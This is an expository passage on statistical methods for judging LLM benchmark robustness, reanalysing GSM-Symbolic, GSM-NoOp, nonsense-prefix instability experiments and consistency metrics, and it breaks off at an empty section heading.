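A paired test of two conditions can't settle claims that involve more than two conditions at once. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 164 programming problems with 27 prompts, which combined different output formats, assigned roles and degrees of urgency. For the GPT-4o models, they report that combining three constraints lowered scores by 3 to 12 points more than the sum of the three separate effects.

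Jadhav and colleagues measured each separate effect from the same baseline run, with one answer per problem. The predicted score for a combination is the baseline score plus the three effects, so errors in the baseline don't cancel. If a model missed three problems in that run that it would usually solve, its baseline would be 1.8 points too low. Each effect would look 1.8 points too favourable, and the prediction for every combination would be 3.7 points too high. One unlucky baseline could make all eight combinations look harmful for that model. It is unlikely to explain the largest reported shortfall from a predicted score, 12.2 points, but that is the most extreme of 40 such figures.

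### Related items, single runs and causes

McNemar's test assumes that items are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions about it. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP. Versions made from one template also form such groups.

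Grouping can matter even more for the difference between two scores. Kotawala compared models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro. One pair differed by 6.6 points, and if the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap reliably. But the gap came mainly from particular subjects. After allowing for this, Kotawala estimated that the comparison would need 13,621 questions, more than the 12,032 in the benchmark.

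A single run per condition also can't show which items became harder. In the worked example the model lost 150 items, but it would have lost about 133 with a harmless perturbation, so most of the losses can't be attributed to the perturbation's effect. Repeated runs help identify the affected items and make the comparison more precise. Miller's paired standard error also works when each item's score is an average over several runs. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired test, by 8 in a paired test, and by only 2 to 4 in a paired test that averages over many runs.

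Finally, a significant result doesn't identify the cause of a change. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 198 graduate-level science questions, then asked a stronger model, Gemini Flash, to revise its answers. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 87.4%, which is highly significant no matter how many correct answers became wrong. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% when it answered the questions without seeing the drafts, so the gain came from using a stronger model, not from revising the drafts.

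A drop in score after perturbation can have several explanations. If a researcher changes the numbers in a set of maths problems, a model might get 150 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 117 right that it had previously got wrong. Any one of three causes could produce this result: the model had memorised the original problems, the new arithmetic is harder, or the new reference answers contain mistakes.

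## How much should scores vary between versions of a template, and what did GSM-Symbolic show?

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) used new versions of school maths problems to argue that language models imitate solutions from their training data rather than reason logically. They reported that models' scores varied from one set of versions to the next and were usually lower than on the original problems. To judge either result, we need to know how much scores would vary by chance.

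The new problems came from *templates*, which are questions with slots for names and numbers. Filling the slots gives one *instantiation*, or version. For example, leaving blanks for the numbers of trays, rolls per tray and rolls sold turns the baker problem into a template.

### The spread to expect from chance

Suppose a researcher turns 100 items from the running example into templates and makes a test set by generating one version from each. As with the harmless perturbation types earlier, the variance of the score is the mean of θ(1 − θ) divided by the number of templates, N. That mean is 0.133 here, so the standard deviation is about 3.7 percentage points. Across 50 such sets, the highest and lowest scores will typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 16 points. The same model could score 72% on one set and 88% on another, even though no set was designed to be harder.

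Readers who know only the average score μ can use the binomial variance, μ(1 − μ)/N, as an upper limit on the variance between sets. Here it gives a standard deviation of 4.0 points. It is an upper limit because it includes variation from drawing easy or hard templates, which can't make the sets differ when they all use the same 100 templates. The actual variance is the binomial variance multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation.

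If a study publishes the standard deviation (SD) across its sets, the same formula implies that the mean of θ(1 − θ) is about N × SD². Dividing that by μ gives the null drop.

### Why 5,000 questions are not 5,000 independent items

Testing a model on 50 versions of each of 100 templates produces 5,000 answers. If the answers were independent, the standard error of an 80% score would be 0.57 points. But a model that solves one version of an easy template will probably solve the other 49 too, so those 49 answers add little information about how it handles other problems.

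For T templates with m versions each, the variance of the average score is

Var(θ)/T + (mean of θ(1 − θ))/(Tm).

In the running example this gives a standard error of 1.7 points, as if the researcher had about 545 independent questions. More versions of each template would barely help, because the effective number of questions can't exceed T/ρ, which is 600 here. To learn more about school maths in general, the researcher needs more templates.

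Differences in difficulty between templates largely cancel when each original is compared with versions of the same template, but the comparison is imprecise because each template has only one original. If the originals are no easier than the versions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.133 × (1/100 + 1/5,000)), or 3.7 points, almost all of it from the 100 original questions. A drop would have to exceed about 7 points to be significant, and the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of a little over 10 points.

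One common way to handle answers that come in groups is to resample whole templates. Analysts draw 100 templates at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each template together, and recalculate the difference. They repeat this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how much the difference depends on which templates the study included.

The other is a *mixed model*, which estimates a separate level of difficulty for each template. If p is the chance of a right answer, the model is

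log(p/(1 − p)) = α + uᵢ + βV.

Here V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The random intercept uᵢ raises or lowers the odds for all questions from template i. β is the change in log-odds from an original question to a new version of the same template. This simple form assumes the change is the same for every template, an assumption that resampling whole templates does not require.

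### Fifty versions of 100 problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 problems at random from the GSM8K test set and wrote a template for each. They generated 50 versions per template and arranged them as 50 sets of 100 questions. They checked ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models solved. The 25 models were mostly small open ones, with up to 27 billion parameters, plus four from OpenAI. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and decoding was greedy except for OpenAI's o1 models, which didn't allow it.

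Nobody chose the GSM-Symbolic problems based on the models' answers, so the drop that selection alone produces when only solved items are perturbed can't explain the results. The debate is about the noise in a single baseline of 100 questions and whether the new numbers make the problems harder.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found it notable that scores varied at all when only names and numbers changed. The best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. They also reported that the score on the original problems was often more than one standard deviation from the average of the 50 sets, usually above it (21 of 25 models). They suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data.

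The table compares some of the GSM-Symbolic results with the binomial limit. The last column is the distance, in standard deviations, between the original score and the average of the 50 sets.

| Model | 100 originals | Average of 50 sets | SD across sets (points) | Binomial limit (points) | Distance of originals (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 3.6 | 4.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 3.5 | 4.6 | +3.3 |
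| Gemma2-9B-it | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 | 4.1 | +2.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 | 3.8 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 91.7% | 2.0 | 2.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 | 2.2 | +0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 1.6 | 2.3 | −0.9 |

For all 25 models, the standard deviation is below the binomial limit, so the spread between sets is no larger than chance on individual questions would produce. The 12- and 15-point ranges are about what we would expect from 50 sets with these standard deviations.

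Where the original problems' score falls relative to the scores on the new sets is more informative. If the original problems were no different from the new versions, their score would be like the score on a 51st set. About 16% of such scores would be more than one standard deviation above the average, so we would expect roughly four of the 25 models to score that high on the originals by chance. Based on the published averages, 20 models did, while Llama3-8B scored more than one standard deviation below its average.

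A difference of one standard deviation is still too small to be significant for any single model. At the 5% level, the original score has to be about two standard deviations from the average. Eight models have original scores further above the average than that, and one has a score further below.

The 25 results are also not independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have convenient numbers, all the models would score higher on them.

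Mirzadeh and colleagues also ran a t-test and found a significant difference for most of the models they showed. But their test treats the original score as exact and checks only whether the average of the 50 sets differs from it. In the running example, the standard error of that average is 0.5 points, so a difference of just over one point is significant. Since the score on 100 originals varies by 3.7 points through luck, about 78% of harmless perturbations would produce a significant result.

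### The ICLR reanalysis

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) uses the published scores to test the same claims. It treats each answer as a coin toss, with the model's average accuracy as the probability of a correct answer, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for each model's score on the 100 originals. For GPT-4o and Llama3-8B-instruct, the scores on all 50 sets fall inside that interval, so we should expect variation of this size.

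The reanalysis then uses Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, to compare each model's accuracy on the original questions and the new versions. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions (Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), and one, Llama3-8B, did significantly better. The other 21 showed no significant difference.

Fisher's test is too conservative for this design because it treats the originals and the versions as unrelated samples. For Gemma2-9B-it, it assumes a standard error of about 4.1 points, so the 7.9-point drop falls just short of significance. The spread across the 50 sets implies a standard error of only 3.0 points, which makes the drop clearly significant. ICLR Blogposts acknowledges that answers from one template are related, but the published data did not include results for each question.

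Two of the four significant results may also come from errors in the published table. Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Gemma-7B-it, have identical averages and standard deviations on the new versions, though their scores on the originals differ by 17 points. The figures for the two Llama3-8B models also match each other, though their original scores differ by 13 points. In each pair, one model's figures were probably copied to the other. If so, the large drop for Gemma-7B and the large gain for Llama3-8B aren't real.

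The reanalysis also tests the models together. Because related models tend to behave alike, it uses one model from each of seven families, first the largest and then the smallest. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the seven differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly go in the same direction. The two-sided p-value is 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest. These are fairly strong results for seven pairs, since even a drop in all seven would give 0.016. However, the test treats the models as independent, even though chance in the choice of the same 100 original questions affects all of them.

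### Larger numbers and longer problems

Even a real difference in scores between the originals and the versions might be due to harder arithmetic in the versions. An ICLR blog post examines the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed in full, a problem about a child's toys. The original has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. The template allows totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it can't generate the original problem.

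To estimate the effect on arithmetic, the reanalysis tested two models on plain addition questions. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the toy problem right an estimated 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is not much smaller than the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. This example shows that the new versions are not always equally hard, but one template isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

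Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they widened some ranges to get enough valid versions, but they don't think arithmetic explains much of the drop. They found that 98.9% of the calculations in Gemma2-9B-it's answers were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. In a problem with four calculations, though, that difference lowers the chance of getting them all right from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would explain about 2 points of this model's 7.9-point drop.

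GSM-Symbolic also tested changing only the names. The original scores were then much closer to the centre of the distribution than when the numbers changed. This suggests that the numbers matter more than the exact wording, but it doesn't show why. The new numbers could be harder, the original ones could have been easier for the models by chance, or the models could have memorised solutions that depend on particular numbers.

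Mirzadeh and colleagues also varied the length of problems by removing a clause or adding one or two. As the problems got longer, scores fell and varied more between sets. The researchers took the greater variation as a sign that models were finding it harder to match problems to patterns from training. A post in ICLR Blogposts replies that binomial variance rises anyway as accuracy falls towards 50%.

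| Problems (Gemma2-9B-it) | Average score | SD across sets (points) | Binomial limit for 100 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clause fewer | 84.4% | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Standard versions | 79.1% | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| One clause more | 68.1% | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Two clauses more | 41.8% | 6.0 | 4.9 |

That explains why the spread grows, but not why it grows so much. With two extra clauses, about 20 of the 25 models have a standard deviation above the binomial limit, which is the most that luck on 100 independent questions can produce. One possible explanation is that these sets contained fewer questions, which would raise the limit. With 50 questions per set, the limit for Gemma2-9B-it would be 7.0 points.

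### Twenty models run again

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models on the 100 originals and the 5,000 versions. This gave them the individual answers that the earlier reanalysis lacked. They fitted a mixed model with a random intercept for each template and refitted it on 2,000 resamples of the templates.

Accuracy was lower on the new versions for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The drop was significant for eight models before correction for multiple tests. After Holm's correction for 20 tests, it was significant only for Phi-2, which fell from 60.0% to 39.7%. The next smallest corrected p-value was 0.25.

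The number of significant results depends somewhat on the method. Długosz and colleagues first fitted each mixed model once, without resampling, and found ten significant drops, one from a fit that did not converge properly. The simpler method of treating the originals as a 51st set gives nine significant drops, which are the eight found with resampling plus Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The new run also supports the suspicion about copied figures. Gemma-7B, which had appeared to lose 24.4 points, lost 0.3, and Llama3-8B, which had appeared to gain 13.6, lost 7.6. Other scores also changed a lot, perhaps because of different model releases or small differences in the prompts. But the average drop for these 20 models was similar, at 5.9 points in the first study and 5.3 in the second.

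A model can be affected even if its change in accuracy isn't statistically significant. Gemma-2-27B-it's accuracy fell by 2.4 points, and its estimated odds of answering a given template correctly were 0.58 times as high on a new version as on the original. The 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 1.81, so the data are compatible with either a large loss or a sizeable gain. With only 100 originals, most of these tests could detect only large effects.

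### Do larger numbers explain the drop?

Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets of problems and found larger ones in the new versions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (the greatest gap between two cumulative distributions) was 0.12, so the share of numbers below some cut-off was 12 percentage points lower in the new versions than in the originals.

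To test whether number size mattered, Długosz and colleagues summed the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem and added the total to the mixed model for each of the eight language models with significant drops. Larger numbers went with significantly lower accuracy in four of the eight. After controlling for number size, they found that the difference between originals and versions was no longer significant for four models, and they conclude that number size accounts for the significance in half of the cases.

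The estimates changed less than this suggests. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, about halfway to no effect on a log scale. For Gemma-2B, it moved only from 0.42 to 0.49. A small shift can move a borderline result across the 5% threshold, so the size of the numbers probably explains part of the drop in these models but not all of it.

The eight models then answered the problems with four other prompts. Two used reworded worked examples, and one of these prompts had headings for the given quantities and the goal. The other two called for a short Python program, so the computer did the arithmetic. The table shows the average drop for the eight models and the drop for Phi-2.

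| Prompt | Average drop, eight models (points) | Drop for Phi-2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.2 | 20.3 |
| Reworded | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Reworded, with headings | 3.2 | 17.0 |
| Python program | −0.4 | −3.6 |
| Python program, with headings | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Five of the eight models had no significant drop with any of the new prompts. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the other three may have relied partly on superficial patterns tied to the original prompt, though they say extreme sensitivity to formatting could also explain the drops.

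Regression to the mean is another explanation. The eight models were chosen for this experiment because their drops were significant in the first run, so luck had probably inflated those drops. The average drop for all 20 models was 5.3 points. If the eight models were no more fragile than the others and the prompt made no difference, their average drop in a second test should be about the same, and with the two reworded prompts it was close to that. Testing the other 12 models with the same prompts would show how much of the change was regression.

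The results with Python programs are harder to explain this way, because the average drop almost disappeared. The pattern is clearest for Phi-2, whose score dropped a lot with two of the three prompts that left the arithmetic to the model, but little or not at all when a computer did the calculations. Phi-2 probably struggled more with larger numbers than with working out which steps to take.

### What the shared direction is worth

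The best evidence for the original claim is that nearly all the models' scores moved in the same direction. If 20 models' scores were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of 19 or more falling would be about 1 in 50,000. But many of these models are related, and they all answered the same 100 original questions, so their scores are not independent.

In the 2026 run, a model's score typically varied by 3.0 points between sets of 100 versions. If the models' luck on the originals was independent, the average drop of 5.3 points would be almost eight standard errors from zero. If all 20 models had exactly the same luck, the drop would be only about 1.7 standard errors from zero, with a two-sided p-value of 0.08. The actual figure is somewhere between these two, so luck on the originals is unlikely to explain the whole drop, even though few of the individual results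 are convincing.

Scores on the full GSM8K test set also suggest that luck had little effect. If the models had been lucky on the 100 original questions, they should have scored higher on those than on the full set of 1,319. In the scores from Mirzadeh and colleagues, the difference averages only 0.6 points. Some luck could still be hidden if the 100 questions were harder than average, but that would be a coincidence.

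The new versions were therefore probably harder for most of these models than the originals, by about 5 points on average. This gives some support to the original claim, but it doesn't show that the models were unable to reason. The gap may come partly from leaked problems, which would make the originals easier, and partly from larger numbers, which would make the new versions harder. Larger numbers certainly appear in the data. A run with new numbers no larger than the original ones would help separate the two effects.

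### A clause about smaller kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested a variant called GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that seems relevant but isn't meant to affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

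The added clause lowered scores far more than new names and numbers did. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% on the standard versions to 63.1%, and o1-preview, the strongest model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. The reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts found a significant drop for every model, and both of its tests on seven models gave a p-value of 0.016, the lowest possible. Luck on 100 baseline questions can't account for drops this large.

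When the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the extra clause, Llama3-8B's score hardly changed, but some weaker models improved a lot.

The meaning of the drop depends on whether the clauses are really irrelevant. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were small might want them left out, so a model that subtracts them may be guessing the purpose of an odd question rather than misunderstanding subtraction.

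An independent rerun in March 2026 tested this idea with GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the rerun used Claude Opus 4.6 to add clauses meant to be irrelevant to 1,000 of the published versions (ten from each of the 100 templates). Removing malformed questions left 945, and GPT-5.5 judged the added clause to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of them.

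On the unfiltered questions, the rerun found drops about as large as those in the 2024 study. On the 117 accepted questions, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero using intervals that accounted for the grouping of questions by template. This is good evidence that ambiguous clauses caused much of the drop on the rerun's own questions, and it makes the same explanation plausible for the 2024 study's questions.

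The filtering could remove the questions that reveal the models' weakness. The judge was a language model, and it may judge a clause relevant for the same reason that the clause leads another model to change its calculation. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses, and the two judges often disagreed. One kept 12% of the questions and the other 36%, although the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Human judges who hadn't seen the models' answers would provide a better test.

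The rerun also used only 117 questions. At an accuracy of around 95%, the margin of error on a single score is about 4 points, so the rerun can rule out a drop like GPT-4o's 32 points on clearly irrelevant clauses, but not a drop of a few points. It also provides no evidence about the 5-point difference between the original problems and the standard versions, because it measured drops from the standard versions.

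### Should an ideal reasoner's score vary at all?

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under the reanalysis's assumptions, and that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly. But they reject treating each answer as a coin toss. They give the example of a pupil who can do all primary school problems and no secondary school ones. On a test with ten of each, this pupil will score 50% every time, whereas treating the score as 20 tosses of a fair coin would predict that it varies.

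Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a true reasoner would either solve both the original question and every version in which only the names had changed, or fail them all. They accept that people make slips, but expect these to be very rare in simple problems. Gemma2-9B's results were not consistent in this way.

This is a reasonable standard for consistency, and some models partly meet it. When Długosz and colleagues varied both names and numbers, Gemma-2-27B-it gave the same result on the original and all 50 versions for 56 of the 100 templates, compared with 10 for Gemma-7B.

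But falling short of this standard isn't evidence that the originals were easier or that the model had memorised them. The test uses only originals the model has solved and compares its accuracy on their versions with 100%. Selecting for success distorts that baseline. For Gemma2-9B, the published spread implies an expected drop of about 11 points when names and numbers both change, even if the originals were just another set of versions.

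## Is a model fragile if its gains and losses cancel?

Suppose new wordings cause the model in the running example to lose 133 items and gain 133 others, so its accuracy stays at 80%. One view is that a perturbation matters only if it changes average accuracy, so this one doesn't matter. Another is that a model whose answers depend on irrelevant text is unreliable even if its average is stable. Mirzadeh and colleagues took something like the second view when they argued that a true reasoner would solve either every renamed version of a problem or none.

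Rerun noise is error under both views, but redraw noise is error only under the first, where the comparison is between two averages. Someone who holds the second view is looking for redraw noise, because it shows that the answer depends on the version of the question.

On the second view, the 266 flips mean little until someone reruns the original items. If the rerun also produces about 266 flips, there is no sign that the new wordings changed anything. If decoding is perfectly repeatable, the rerun produces no flips, and the wordings caused all 266. Most models fall in between. In Faghih and colleagues' TruthfulQA results, wording accounts for about 10.6 of the 17.2 points of disagreement for Qwen-3 8B.

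Whether a model is fragile when its gains and losses cancel depends on how it is used. A company that answers thousands of customer questions a month, and pays the same for every mistake, loses nothing if 133 errors disappear and 133 others replace them. But a hospital might test a model on 50 important questions and rely on it because it got them right. If staff later ask the same questions at the end of a long conversation, some of the answers may change, and the test won't have shown which ones.

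### Ten thousand tokens of nonsense

An experiment published in July 2026 measured the effect of putting meaningless text before a question, both on average and for individual questions. It used 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified (a set of short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Eight models answered each question 20 times on its own and 20 times after a meaningless text. There were ten texts, each containing 10,000 tokens of invented words such as "grfogdm" and "dhnypju".

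For each question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the text minus its accuracy without it. The average of Δᵢ is the change in the benchmark score. For OpenAI's gpt-5.5, that change was at most 0.9 points in either direction on each of the four benchmarks.

The researchers also calculated two other metrics. *Instability* is the average of |Δᵢ|, the size of the change regardless of its direction. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on one question and rises from 60% to 90% on another, the average effect is zero but the instability is 30 points. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average drop in accuracy on the 10% of questions where accuracy falls most.

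After a correction for noise, instability reached 13.6 points (a Gemini 3.1 model on GPQA) and worst-tail degradation reached 53.2 points (Mistral Large 3, also on GPQA). But the Gemini model's gains and losses didn't cancel. Before the correction, its gains came to about 12.5 points per question and its losses to only 4, so its average score rose by 8.5 points. Mistral Large 3 mostly got worse.

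GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro is a better example of cancellation. Its average accuracy was 78.0% and didn't change, but its instability was 4.3 points and accuracy on the worst tenth of its questions fell by 19.7 points. With a prompt to think step by step, the average effect was still zero, but instability fell to 1.3 points and the loss on the worst tenth to 6.4 points.

Some of the changes look like ordinary slips. When a question asked for 22 ÷ 2 + 9, gpt-5.4 gave 19 in one answer after the nonsense text. In an answer without the text, it also started with 19 but corrected itself to 20.

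### Why both metrics are positive without any effect

Both metrics would be above zero even if the nonsense text had no effect. A model that solves a question half the time might, by chance, get 12 of 20 right without the text and 9 of 20 with it. Across many questions, these chance differences cancel in the average effect, but not in the instability, which uses their absolute values. Picking the worst tenth selects the questions on which the model happened to do well without the text and badly with it.

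In the running example, if θ is the chance of a right answer over repeated runs, a text with no effect would produce an instability of about 8 points and a worst-tail degradation of about 20 points with 20 answers per item in each condition. With one answer per item in each condition, the instability would equal the flip rate, 27 points. Adding more items to the benchmark wouldn't lower this noise floor. Collecting more answers per item would, but halving it takes roughly four times as many.

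To estimate the noise floor for each real model, the researchers simulated experiments in which the text had no effect. They drew the answers for both conditions at random from those the model had given without the text, then calculated the two metrics. They did this 1,000 times and subtracted the resulting floor from the observed value. This method slightly underestimates the noise, because a model that got a question right 20 times out of 20 can never miss it in the simulation.

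The table shows some of the results in percentage points. The last two columns give worst-tail degradation after correcting for noise, by subtraction in the first and by a split-sample method in the second.

| Model and benchmark | Instability | Noise floor | Worst-tail degradation | Noise floor | After subtraction | Split sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 4.6 | 2.2 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
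| gpt-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 6.7 | 2.1 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 6.5 | 2.2 | 30.7 | 11.0 | 19.7 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPQA | 8.5 | 5.5 | 26.1 | 18.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 model, GPQA | 16.4 | 2.8 | 34.0 | 12.4 | 21.6 | 27.3 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 13.9 | 2.6 | 65.3 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 61.7 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GPQA, the noise floor makes up about two thirds of the raw instability and 70% of the raw degradation. Without correcting for it, the model would look almost as unstable as gpt-5.4 (9.8 points). After the correction, gpt-5.4 is about twice as unstable as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (6.2 points against 3.0).

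For the split-sample estimate, the researchers randomly split the answers to each question into two halves. They used one half to find the worst tenth of the questions and the other to measure the loss on those questions, then averaged the results over 200 such splits.

The split-sample estimates are higher than the subtracted ones in every row. Subtraction removes too much when there are real effects, because those effects strongly influence which questions end up in the worst tenth, and luck contributes less than in the simulation. The estimates for GPQA are rough, since a tenth of its questions is only 19. The 95% interval for Mistral Large 3 runs from 40 to 75 points.

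### Is it the nonsense or the particular text?

The changes also recur. When the researchers calculated Δᵢ separately from each half of the answers, the two sets of changes had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam. Rerun noise alone would produce a correlation of about zero, so the text did change the model's chance of answering particular questions correctly.

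These checks remove rerun noise but not redraw noise, because both halves can include answers given after the same texts, and other texts might have lowered accuracy on other questions. The researchers tested this with gpt-5.4 by replacing the invented words with random tokens, web pages or a series of unrelated questions and answers. The changes caused by different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. So if one irrelevant text lowers accuracy on a question, another is somewhat more likely to do so too, but the effect depends heavily on the particular text.

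The changes also depend on the number of invented tokens. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

For small open models, the researchers avoided rerun noise by measuring the probability that the model gave to the right option instead of sampling answers. They used 500 questions from the original MMLU and texts of 1,000 tokens. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B, the average changed by only 0.1 points, while the worst tenth lost 40.7 points. Since none of that loss is rerun noise, it is strong evidence that a stable average can hide large changes.

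Still, worst-tail degradation measures only the questions that lose the most. If a text raises scores on some questions and lowers them on others, with no average effect, a metric built from the best tenth would make the same text look helpful. Users who care about the total number of errors should count both gains and losses.

The questions that change are also different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.02. Noise can weaken a correlation, but a true correlation of 0.30 would still have measured at least 0.22 here. Removing a few badly written questions from the benchmark therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Ambiguity ratings from three other models didn't predict which questions would change either.

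### Do uncertain questions change more?

If uncertain answers were the most likely to change, users could look out for them. The researchers measured gpt-5.4's uncertainty about each question by multiplying its shares of right and wrong answers without the text. This product is highest when the model is right half the time. Across all 1,690 questions, uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the squared change in accuracy.

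Much of this correlation comes from rerun noise. With 20 answers in each condition, chance alone gives the change a standard deviation of about 16 points if θ is 0.5 but only 7 points if θ is 0.95. Uncertain questions would therefore show larger changes even if the text had no effect. The uncertainty and the change were also calculated from the same baseline answers, so their errors were related.

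When the researchers used separate runs to measure uncertainty and change, the correlation fell to 0.21. This probably understates the real relationship, because each measurement uses fewer answers and is therefore noisier. The researchers estimate that the extra noise would limit even a perfect relationship to a correlation of about 0.43. The observed value is about half that limit, so the underlying correlation may be closer to 0.5.

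Answers to uncertain questions therefore seem to change more. But uncertainty hardly predicted whether the model would do better or worse on those questions, so users can use it to find answers that need checking, though not to identify which answers the text has made worse.

### Consistency as a sign of a correct answer

*Is This Your Final Answer?* also takes the second view. It compared 30 answers to each original prompt with 30 to perturbed ones, which add a sentence on a related topic before the question, such as a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The added sentence isn't meant to affect the answer or shift average performance.

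Its metric, Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), compares the answers themselves, regardless of whether they are right. C3 is 1 minus the distance between the distributions of answers to the original and perturbed prompts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a high score. The study covers 16 models on six benchmarks and ten more models on one of those benchmarks, a high school statistics test.

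C3 also needs a noise floor. Two samples of 30 answers usually differ a little even if they come from the same distribution. If a model chooses between two answers with equal probability, the share of answers that pick the first will differ between the samples by about 10 points on average. If it chooses one of them 95% of the time, the difference will be about 4 points. Unless the calculation corrects for this, C3 will be lower for questions the model is uncertain about, even if the added sentence has no effect.

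For comparison, the paper includes a score called self-consistency, which measures how often the model gives the same answer when given the identical prompt again. This score depends only on rerun noise. The researchers tested how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

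On average across the 16 models, C3 did better than self-consistency on all six benchmarks. The largest gain was on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (0.722 against 0.643), and the smallest was on FActScore, which checks the facts in longer texts (0.873 against 0.858). Adding context therefore seems to reveal something about correctness that repeating the same prompt doesn't, but repetition alone already provides most of the information that C3 does.

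The paper also uses C3 to diagnose benchmarks. It calls questions "brittle" if models do well on them but have low consistency, and suggests that success on these questions comes from surface patterns or leaked test data. But "low" means below the median across all the questions, so about half will always count as low, even if the added sentences have no effect. Questions that most models solve 80% of the time could easily be labeled brittle because of rerun noise alone.

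### Does robustness come with high accuracy?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models become robust on a task as they become good at it, so researchers may not need to work as hard on robustness as a separate goal. They tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each model answered every question in 24 configurations, which varied the wording, the worked examples, the temperature and the amount of added noise. A question counted as robust only if all 24 answers agreed.

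Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure. On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 95 to 97%, and between 81 and 94% of the questions were robust. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the robust share with a random baseline of 33 to 54% and conclude that chance doesn't explain the robustness.

The random baseline assumes that every question is equally hard, so it equals the lowest possible worst-of-k score, μᵏ. Any variation in difficulty raises the score above this baseline. In the running example, the baseline for 24 configurations is 0.5%, but the model would answer 14% of the items correctly in all 24, even though each answer is an independent random draw once θ is fixed.

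A fairer baseline would allow for differences between questions. Suppose accuracy is 96%, the probability θ of answering a question correctly follows a Beta distribution across questions, and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.5. The model would then answer 86% of the questions correctly in all 24 configurations, which is within the range reported for IMDB. The results show that most of these questions are very easy for the models, but not whether the remaining inconsistency comes from the configurations or from rerun noise. Running a single configuration 24 times would help to answer that.

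### Does brittleness persist in larger models?

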